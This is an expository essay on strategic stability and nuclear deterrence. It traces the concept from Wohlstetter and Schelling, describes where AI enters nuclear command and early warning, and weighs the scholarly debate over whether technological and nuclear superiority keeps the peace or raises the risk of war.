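# Technological Superiority, Strategic Stability and the Governance of Military Algorithms

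## What strategic stability means and where algorithms enter nuclear forces

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms. It includes crisis stability, in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to fire first, and arms-race stability, in which neither feels pressure to build up its forces in response to the other. The idea dates from the 1950s, when American strategists realized that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack. Analysts have used it ever since to judge new military technology, now including artificial intelligence (AI).

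Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan hold theirs outside the treaty. All nine are modernising their arsenals and investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They are partly seeking technological superiority, a lead over rivals in AI, sensors, missile defence and precision weapons. Strategists disagree about whether such a lead makes nuclear war less likely, and governments disagree about what rules military AI needs.

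### Where the idea came from

Michael Gerson, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), traces thinking about strategic stability to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie held that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that no victory would be worth having if the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected the bombs to be used against the other side's atomic forces, and thought a well-planned surprise attack could decide the war. Strategists now use the term "counterforce" for Borden's kind of attack, which targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Fear of such an attack grew in Washington even while the United States was far ahead, with 428 atomic weapons in 1951 to the Soviet Union's 25. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper of the period, warned that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent,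 but as an incitement to war".

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, gave this worry its classic form in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, and that a count of each side's weapons before the war is a poor guide to that ability. Most commentators then believed that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancelled each other out. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive the attack. He put the odds of one surviving at about one in a million, even if the Air Force spread them over ten sites in extraordinarily strong shelters.

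Wohlstetter argues that a retaliatory force must clear six hurdles. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can look for the weakest point. Most of the current debate about AI concerns survival and the decision to retaliate.

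In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up at war because each worried about what the other feared. He developed the point in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, treats that book as the first extended theory of crisis stability. Schelling recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that the word "stability" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance and an unstable one quickly collapses. Gavin (2026) writes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that historians still disagree about whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling had the idea first.

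If fear of a first strike is itself a danger, a state may want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack, an idea that seemed odd to people at the time. Schelling recounts that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviet Union building invulnerable retaliatory forces. When some senators asked why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara answered that Soviet leaders would not consider attacking the United States unless they thought an American attack might come first. Similar reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty in which the two superpowers limited their defences against ballistic missiles. A few analysts did see a drawback to "too much stability", because the Soviet Union might feel free to attack Western Europe if the United States could no longer credibly threaten nuclear war.

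### A disputed term

Governments have never settled on one meaning of strategic stability. Acton cites three definitions from Edward Warner, a US arms-control negotiator. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a security environment of peaceful and harmonious relations. American officials mostly use the narrowest definition. Acton writes that Russian officials use the term like "diplomatic spackling paste", and at times they include the balance of conventional forces. Many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and conclude that it does not transfer directly to a relationship in which the United States is so much stronger. The Soviet Union and the United States did agree on a use of the term in a joint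 statement of June 1990. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), the statement tied the term closely to the technical question of whether either side could gain by striking first.

Acton's own definition is narrower than any of Warner's. He considers a deterrence relationship stable when neither state has, or thinks it has, a reason to change how it arms, deploys or uses its forces out of fear that the other will go nuclear first in a crisis. On this view, crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state can fire within minutes or hours. Within hours or days it can raise the alert level of its forces, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move weapons it already has, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he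 sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the Americans had studied a first strike the summer before. Over years it can build more weapons.

The concept has had critics from the start, and Wohlstetter became one of them. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse rejected it, arguing that countries do not go to war simply because they mistakenly believe the other side might attack. Acton grants that politics drives conflict and claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pushed into firing by the fear that someone else is about to. Christopher Ford, who also contributed to the 2013 volume, wants a broader definition and argues for it again in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. The narrow definition works better for judging sensors and software because it picks out a particular pressure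 that a piece of equipment can raise or lower, whereas almost anything can affect the harmony of international relations.

Theorists of strategic stability always had other aims as well. Gavin compares Schelling's writing on arms control with a memo Schelling sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis in July 1961. In it, Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should serve mainly to raise the enemy's sense of risk, and that destroying targets was secondary. The United States sought both safety from nuclear war and leverage from the fear of it, and these aims often conflicted.

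### Forces that can strike second

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States get it from four kinds of force, and an attacker has to counter each differently.

A missile submarine on patrol in deep water is very hard to find, so its commander does not need to fire early for fear of losing the chance to fire. It is easier to follow when it leaves port or passes through narrow waters, which British and Chinese submarines have to do. Mobile missiles are carried on large trucks, known as transporter erector launchers, and may have moved by the time an attacker has located and aimed at them. They usually carry smaller payloads and are less accurate than fixed missiles. Sending them out of their garrisons in a crisis can also alarm the other side and, as Acton notes, raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

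Silos cannot be hidden, so their survival depends on reinforced concrete and on being numerous and far apart, which forces an attacker to spend many accurate warheads on them. Their missiles can also be launched quickly. The United States gave up its early Atlas and Titan missiles because fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile's flight, and turned to the solid-fuelled Minuteman. Missiles that are ready at once allow launch on warning, in which a state fires when its sensors report an attack, before the attack lands. Bombers are the easiest force to destroy on the ground, but commanders can send them up early and call them back. That protection is expensive. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that about four percent of American bombers were in the air at any moment in the 1950s, including aircraft without bombs, though many people at the time believed the figure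 was a third.

By 2013, according to Acton, every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both. Rivals have an interest in finding them. A state that could destroy most of an opponent's weapons before launch and intercept the rest in flight would achieve what strategists call damage limitation. Early in the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy an opponent's weapons before launch. Accurate conventional missiles have since become another possible means, at least in the view of the states that fear them.

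### From sensor to order

A nuclear weapon that survives an attack is useless without an order to use it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, sensors, computers and links that warn leaders of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The arrangements are secret and differ from country to country. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that American usage of the term NC3 covers a whole set of infrastructure, from situational awareness to the management of forces, while Chinese usage refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems.

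Nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, distinguishes older rule-based systems from newer machine learning. Programmers write a rule-based system as a long series of if-then instructions covering each case. In machine learning, engineers train a model on data, and the model finds patterns that nobody wrote down. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reserve the term AI in NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) for machine-learning systems.

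The chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. Rule-based software raises an alarm when their signals match criteria that engineers set in advance. The Soviet Oko system, which wrongly reported an American attack in 1983, used no machine learning. A trained model might recognise a launch sooner and would often report a confidence level, but it would have to be trained largely on simulated data because there is no large record of nuclear attacks.

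Officers then assess whether the alarm is real, who fired, and what the missiles will hit. Ordinary software can use fixed formulas to project an impact point from a missile's track. Machine learning could compare the warning with large volumes of other data in real time and flag unusual activity, which might leave leaders more time to think. The drawback is the "black box" problem. People often cannot reconstruct how a model got from its data to its conclusion, which they would badly want to do in these few minutes.

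At the point of decision, older automation mostly supplied plans that staff had prepared beforehand. The Soviet Perimeter system was an exception, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Most accounts describe a system that, on detecting a nuclear attack, tried to reach the General Staff and, if it got no answer, passed launch authority to local commanders. Machine learning could add decision-support systems, which gather, rank or interpret information and propose options to a human who decides. Su and colleagues observe that developers of such tools have to rely on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from.

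The last step is sending the launch order. In the United States, a human must activate the Emergency Action Message, after which automated equipment carries the order to commanders in the field. Perimeter would have transmitted it by rocket. This step needs exact, authenticated messages, so a system that infers from patterns has little to offer. Such a system could be more useful for revising targets as enemy forces move, or for guiding the weapon itself. Russia has gone furthest in weapon guidance with Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously, though Horowitz notes a dispute over how close it is to deployment.

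### Four uses of AI

Some of the AI that matters most to nuclear stability is outside NC3, and arguments about "AI and nuclear weapons" go wrong when they fail to distinguish between different uses.

Surveillance and tracking software looks for the other side's forces before anyone has fired. It might combine drone and satellite images to follow mobile launchers, or search underwater sound for submarines. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean set out to build ocean datasets and train models that would track better than people. Good tracking threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. Early warning uses similar pattern recognition to look for an attack already on its way, but its effect on a rival can be the opposite, because good early warning protects a state's own ability to retaliate.

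Commanders of conventional forces also use decision support, and their choices in the first days of a war shape the situation nuclear decision-makers face later. Horowitz adds that if AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may adopt launch on warning or give subordinates launch authority in advance.

The remaining use is in conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces, including precise missiles, drones and cyber operations. Conventional and nuclear forces are often physically entangled. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either type of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI therefore describe how an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite for conventional reasons could look to its owner like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. States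 without nuclear weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia, including bases for long-range bombers, with 117 drones that had undergone some form of AI training. SIPRI (2026) cites the operation in urging nuclear-armed states to revisit the concept of strategic stability.

### A human in, on or out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. For example, if a program detects missile launches and can put forces on alert, a human in the loop must approve the alert before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the program raises the alert by itself while an officer watches and can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the program raises the alert and nobody is in a position to intervene. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks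 targets without further human action once activated, may operate with a supervisor on the loop or without a supervisor.

These are common working definitions, but Su and colleagues found that states attach different meanings to the phrases and to "human control" itself. A demanding version of human control requires that a person with enough time, information and authority makes, or can stop, a decision to use force. An officer who has thirty seconds and sees only what the software has selected is in the loop but may control very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes this worse.

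Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. But states have yet to define which actions these promises cover. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" appears to include warning and assessment, which a pledge about the launch decision alone would not cover.

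### The setting in 2026

They are having this discussion with few working agreements in place. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough given China's build-up. In May the NPT review conference, which meets every five years, ended without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Governments are investing in deterrence. The United States is pursuing a much larger missile defence called Golden Dome, and President Emmanuel Macron said in March that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

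## The case that technological superiority keeps the peace

Supporters of technological superiority believe that a nuclear-armed state is safer well ahead of its rivals than evenly matched with them. They accept that nobody would come out of a nuclear war well, but they expect rivals to start fewer confrontations with a state that is far ahead, and to back down sooner in those they do start. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, has built a theory of how this works and tested it on past crises. Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon under the Trump administration, argues for a related position.

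People who say that superiority works can mean that it wins wars, that it wins crises, or that it prevents nuclear war. One of these claims can be true when another is false. An army with better drones might win a conventional war so quickly that the loser, if it has nuclear weapons, considers using them. A government might win a crisis by running a risk of nuclear war that a more cautious one would have refused. Most of the statistical evidence is about crises, and drawing any conclusion about nuclear war from it requires a further argument.

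### Why a lead should deter

The argument, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarizes it, is that the weaker state has more reason to back down in a crisis because it knows it would fare worse if the crisis escalated to nuclear war. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, calls the scholars who hold this view the nuclear competition school.

The argument long lacked an explanation for why the state with more warheads should be bolder when both sides have a second-strike capability and a nuclear war would ruin both. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tried to provide one using the theory of brinkmanship, which goes back to Schelling. A government cannot easily convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can put forces on alert or stop ships at sea, and each such step raises the chance that a war starts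 anyway. In such a crisis, the side that tolerates more risk gets its way. Kroenig adds that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can tolerate a higher chance of one.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each government would lose 10 units by giving in, and that in a nuclear war the stronger one would lose 100 and the weaker one 200. If standing firm leads either to victory or to war, the stronger government does better by standing firm as long as the chance of war is below 10/100, or 10 percent. The weaker government's limit is 10/200, or 5 percent, so it should back down once the risk passes that point. Each limit is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from war, so a state can tolerate more risk either because it would lose less in a war or because it cares more about the dispute.

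Kroenig compares the two sides' losses in a nuclear war by counting the warheads each could launch, the cities they would devastate and the people they would kill. Critics doubt that leaders think this way. A president who expects to lose thirty cities may not feel bolder just because the enemy would lose sixty. Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in a 2019 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book that the comparison does not overturn the established academic view of superiority between states that can destroy each other.

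Damage limitation would save lives if deterrence failed. It also reduces the losses a state expects from war, which raises the risk it can tolerate during a crisis. AI could change how much each side expects to lose, even if nobody builds another warhead, by finding mobile launchers or guiding interceptors. Governments have long wanted this kind of advantage. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom the Carnegie Endowment quotes, write that both Cold War superpowers understood the benefits of "nuclear primacy", roughly the ability to disarm the other side with a first strike, and that "neither was willing to risk falling behind".

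### Allies and rivals

A state's threats are harder to believe when it makes them on behalf of another state. If the United States promises to defend Japan or Poland, it is offering to enter a war that could lead to nuclear strikes on American cities. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech at the National War College in May, Colby (2026) warned that American strategy cannot assume the United States will be the more determined side. In a war close to its own territory, the adversary may have more to lose by giving in than the United States does, including its leaders' political survival. A military lead is one way for the United States to compensate for this difference in stakes.

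According to Pentagon testimony reprinted in *Documentation* (*Journal of Policy & Strategy*, 2026), American nuclear weapons are meant to deter China from using nuclear weapons first in a conflict, and from believing that it could use its arsenal to make the United States accept a fait accompli, such as a quick seizure of territory. Their role is "not to fight and win a nuclear war". American nuclear protection is also meant to give allies the security they need to invest in their own conventional defences.

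Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, extends the case to AI and other new technology. He argues that nobody can judge a technology's effect on stability without considering geopolitics, particularly which states will have it. He expects new technology to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies have it, because they want to preserve the existing order and would use their advantage to deter states that want to overturn it. A rival with the same lead might use it to attack or extract concessions. On this view, the United States should stay ahead partly to keep others from getting ahead.

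This part of the case works best if American leaders are content with the status quo and their rivals can see that they are. A rival that doubts this may treat the American lead as preparation for a first strike, and opponents of superiority start their argument from that risk.

### Who wins nuclear crises

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior project, a widely used data set. They range from the Korean War in 1950 to the aftermath of the 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament. He paired the opposing nuclear-armed states in each crisis and recorded each state's result separately, which gave him 52 observations. For each one, he looked at whether the state had more nuclear weapons than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals.

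States with more nuclear weapons achieved their goals 53 percent of the time, and states with fewer did so 15 percent of the time. In many crises, neither side got what it wanted. The pattern held when Kroenig controlled for conventional military strength and for the possibility that some states are more likely to get into nuclear crises. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he estimates that superior states are more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, recalls that he began the research expecting to find no effect.

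Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*. They studied whether nuclear weapons help a state's compellent threats succeed. A compellent threat is meant to make others give something up or change their behaviour, while a deterrent threat is meant to keep things as they are. Of the more than 200 compellent threats they examined, those by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 30 percent for those by other states.

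Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons why nuclear weapons would be poor tools of coercion. First, the weapons are bad at seizing things. If Pakistan attacked Indian forces in Kashmir with nuclear weapons, it would kill people it regards as kin and could make parts of the territory uninhabitable. Second, if Pakistan threatened New Delhi instead, carrying out the threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention. A coercing state wants something it has so far lived without, so the gain is seldom worth such consequences, and the target knows this. Sechser and Fuhrmann point to a series of failed American threats against much weaker opponents, including Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, and Serbia in 1999.

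### Why the two studies disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree with Kroenig partly because they asked different questions. They compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, whereas Kroenig compared states with more nuclear weapons to states with fewer. Kroenig also included every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states, whether or not anyone made a compellent threat. He counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory. China had held military exercises and issued hostile statements, mainly to discourage Taiwan from moving towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that if American nuclear superiority had any effect there, which they doubt, it deterred an attack rather than coercing anyone.

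Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, have a stronger example in the Congo crisis of 1964. The United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers, who rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels, and Moscow denounced the operation. The data record the crisis as a win for Washington, but Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that the United States had made no demands and won no concessions from the Soviet Union.

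Kroenig answers that deterring and compelling are often impossible to distinguish. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was defending the status quo that existed before the Soviet missiles arrived, but trying to change the one that existed afterwards. He thinks it safer to study all the confrontations than to exclude some because of a doubtful label.

The objection about deterrence is weaker than Sechser and Fuhrmann suggest when the question is whether superiority keeps the peace. Supporters of superiority mostly want to stop rivals from attacking allies or seizing territory, so successful deterrence is what they hope to find. But they have difficulty showing that superiority caused it. China may never have intended to attack Taiwan in 1996, in which case there was no attack for a larger arsenal to prevent.

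The two sides also count the same crises differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the superior side won only 10 of the 20, no better than a coin flip. But their own table lists no winner for eight of the other ten. In the twelve crises with a winner, the superior side won or was among the winners in ten. Kroenig counts eleven because he scores the 1969 border war between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, while the data set lists it as a stalemate. On this point Kroenig has the better argument. Still, the United States was among the winners in seven of the ten, and it had wealth and alliances as well as warheads. Twenty crises are too few to separate these advantages reliably.

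Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that Kroenig makes his sample look larger than it is. For example, he records the Cuban missile crisis as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat. They compare this to an exit poll that counts every voter twice, once for one candidate and once against the other. Kroenig responds that researchers in this field normally count participants, because both sides in a crisis can succeed or fail, and that the pattern is visible even if one counts whole crises. By that count, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 percent. Counting participants makes sense, but Kroenig's 52 observations are not independent, because they come from only 20 crises.

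The treatment of allies matters more because it changes the result. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, which had more nuclear weapons. Kroenig also pairs the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which had smaller arsenals than it did. Sechser and Fuhrmann say this turns a case against the theory into four observations in its favour. When they credit each state with its allies' weapons, the effect of superiority disappears. Kroenig thinks this is unreasonable and cites the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw while the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against them. He prefers to exclude states with a nuclear-armed protector and reports that his main findings hold when he does. Berlin and Suez suggest that allied weapons matter in some crises but not in others, so neither method is right for every crisis.

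Kroenig (2013) argues that a new data set should broadly agree with established ones, and that the data Sechser compiled on threats give bizarre results. In some tests, states with less military power were more successful at coercing others. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that researchers should judge data by the collection methods, not by whether the results are surprising. They add that leaders of weak states often have good reasons to resist a powerful challenger, such as protecting their reputation and their standing at home. As Kroenig says, this explains why weak states resist threats but not why their own threats would be more successful.

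Both studies may have a deeper problem, because states choose when to issue threats and when to resist them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that each camp has drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies do not deal adequately with this strategic selection. A weak state that expects to lose may concede before anyone threatens it, and the stronger state's success never enters the data. The confrontations that researchers can see would then be mostly those in which the target had some reason to hold out.

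### What the crisis record can support

Later work on the same cases has mostly contradicted Kroenig. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports a re-analysis of both data sets by Logan, which found little evidence that the nuclear balance affects crises or compellent threats. Higgins, Dezzani Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that whether a state's weapons could survive an attack mattered more than how many it had. If they are right, a state gains more from protecting its forces than from outnumbering its opponent's, but they caution against strong conclusions because the sample is small and the results depend on the statistical model.

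Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the history itself. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), different crises work by different logics, so results can be expected to change with the cases researchers choose and how they code them. An average over Suez, Kargil and the Cuban missile crisis may not describe any of them.

The evidence has two further limits that more careful coding would not remove. First, it concerns the number of nuclear weapons, and no one has a comparable record for leads in AI, sensors or missile defence. Second, none of the 20 crises ended in nuclear war, so they cannot show whether superiority makes nuclear war less likely. If superior states win because they accept a higher risk of war, as Kroenig argues, they could win most of their crises and still make nuclear war more likely over many of them. Supporters would reply that weaker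 states foresee this and avoid starting crises. That is plausible, but a study of how crises end cannot test a claim about crises that never happened.

### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration's official policy is to pursue a technological lead. Elbridge Colby told the Senate in March that the new National Defense Strategy puts the president's "peace through strength" approach into practice (*Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy*, 2026). In June the president directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The programmes under this policy rest on different claims about superiority.

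The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly about winning wars. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

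The memo makes the command responsible for producing large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

The Golden Dome missile defence programme is an example of damage limitation. President Trump announced it in January 2025 and ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against attacks by major powers as well as smaller states. Earlier administrations had built the homeland interceptor system mainly to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The order also listed a secure American second-strike capability among its aims. In Kroenig's model, even an imperfect defence would help, because a president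 who expected fewer warheads to get through could tolerate more risk in a crisis. Whether the defence can work well enough to change a president's decisions, and how Russia and China would respond, are separate questions.

Colby's nuclear policy concerns wars that have already begun. At a Strategic Command symposium on 5 August, he said he worried less about a surprise mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which someone uses nuclear weapons locally and the fighting spreads. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports his view that the consequences of a large strike would deter any country capable of launching one. He argued that a small strike is harder to deter if the president can respond only with a huge attack or not at all. He therefore wants "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us". Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials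 Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that a review of US nuclear forces will recommend more such options below the strategic level.

Colby said that these options should offer a chance of managing escalation without "an inexorable spiral". No two nuclear-armed states have fought a limited nuclear war, so he has no record to draw on, and the crisis studies do not provide the missing evidence. He does not regard superiority as a substitute for diplomacy. Defense Daily's *Colby: Arms Control Must Evolve Beyond Treaties* reports that he called for arms control alongside a credible deterrent and described talks with China as realistic.

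### The view from Beijing and Moscow

China's government presents its military AI as a way of catching up. In its 2019 defence white paper, it said that the People's Liberation Army still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and warned of technological surprise and a growing gap between generations of technology. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and included military uses such as support for command decisions, war games and equipment.

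Chinese military writers describe a shift from "informationised" war, in which networks and data decide the outcome, to "intelligentised" war, in which AI does. On this view, an army that misses the shift will be a generation behind, however many soldiers or missiles it has. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China should speed up its development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. China officially calls this programme defensive and says it will not join a nuclear arms race, but Perry World House notes continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. China drew attention to that expansion with a missile test in the Pacific in July 2026.

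Russia has fewer resources, but its leaders have made a similar argument. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly on it. His remarks, like the Chinese white paper, present falling behind as a danger in itself. American supporters of superiority agree, but they also argue that an American lead is safe because the United States wants to preserve the existing order. The Chinese and Russian governments object to parts of that order, so they have no reason to find this argument reassuring.

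## The case that superiority makes nuclear rivals less secure

Opponents of superiority argue that the leaders of a weaker state, facing a rival with better sensors, more accurate missiles and growing missile defences, have to ask how many of their own weapons would survive an attack. If very few would, they have good reason to build more weapons in peacetime and to fire sooner in a crisis. Both responses endanger the stronger state as well. The argument applies even if neither state wants a war.

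### The fear of going second

Schelling illustrated the problem with a burglary. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and finds an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But either may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and whoever fires first is more likely to survive. In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) points out that business partners face the same problem when each might run off with the firm's money.

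Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, quantified this fear in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, and called that probability the "critical risk".

In a simple model, a state loses nothing if peace holds, L1 in a nuclear war that it starts, and L2 in one that its rival starts. If it strikes first, it loses L1 for certain, while if it waits, it loses q × L2 on average, where q is the chance that the rival attacks. Striking is therefore the better choice when q is greater than L1/L2.

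Suppose L1 is 80 and L2 is 100. The state prefers to wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.8. Its rival then deploys sensors and missiles that could destroy most of the state's forces in a first strike, and L2 rises to 160. The threshold falls to 0.5. The state has the same weapons and aims, but it would now fire on much weaker evidence of an attack. If its forces were so secure that L1 and L2 were equal, it would gain nothing by striking first even if it were sure an attack was coming.

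Ellsberg applied the idea to slow-firing missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to think that the United States might attack. By this reasoning, adding firepower could make the United States more likely to be attacked. Ellsberg preferred missiles on submarines, which would survive a Soviet strike but add little to an American first strike.

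Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and the formula leaves out a great deal. A leader who is losing a conventional war, or who expects to fall from power, may see peace as a loss too. If the loss from peace is L0, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). With L0 at 20, the two thresholds above fall to 0.75 and about 0.43. The formula also allows only two choices, though a frightened government can disperse its missiles, call its rival or offer terms. Nobody can put reliable figures on these losses, and the formula omits a leader's horror at starting a nuclear war.

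It also treats the chance of an attack as given, whereas Schelling asked whether mutual fear could raise it. He found that between rational and fully informed players, fear either makes no difference or leads straight to war, which is less alarming than the burglar story suggests. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then assumed that each side had some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With these values, a state should strike if its rival's chance is above 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance, both wait, and worrying about each other's worries doesn't make an attack more likely. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other has to attack to forestall it, the first side knows this, and both attack at once.

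Fear builds gradually if people are nervous or their warning systems make mistakes. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. A technological lead can set off this process by making a surprise attack more dangerous for the side that is behind.

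### Why a peaceful lead still looks threatening

Kroenig answers that the United States would use its lead to preserve the existing order. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why a rival might arm even if it believed this about the current American government. Leaders change, and a government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors, so the rival has to plan for how a later government could use the weapons.

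The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. British ministers saw the threat from the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

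According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a rival can restore its security by spending less than the first state did, and the competition tends to settle down. If attack is easier, each state has to respond quickly to small changes, and in a crisis it may be able to protect itself only by moving first.

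Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. A missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because its owner gains nothing by firing first and would suffer terrible retaliation. City defences and weapons that destroy missiles in their silos are offensive, because they could let their owner attack and escape retaliation. Golden Dome can therefore look defensive to Washington but seem to Beijing to be part of a first-strike force.

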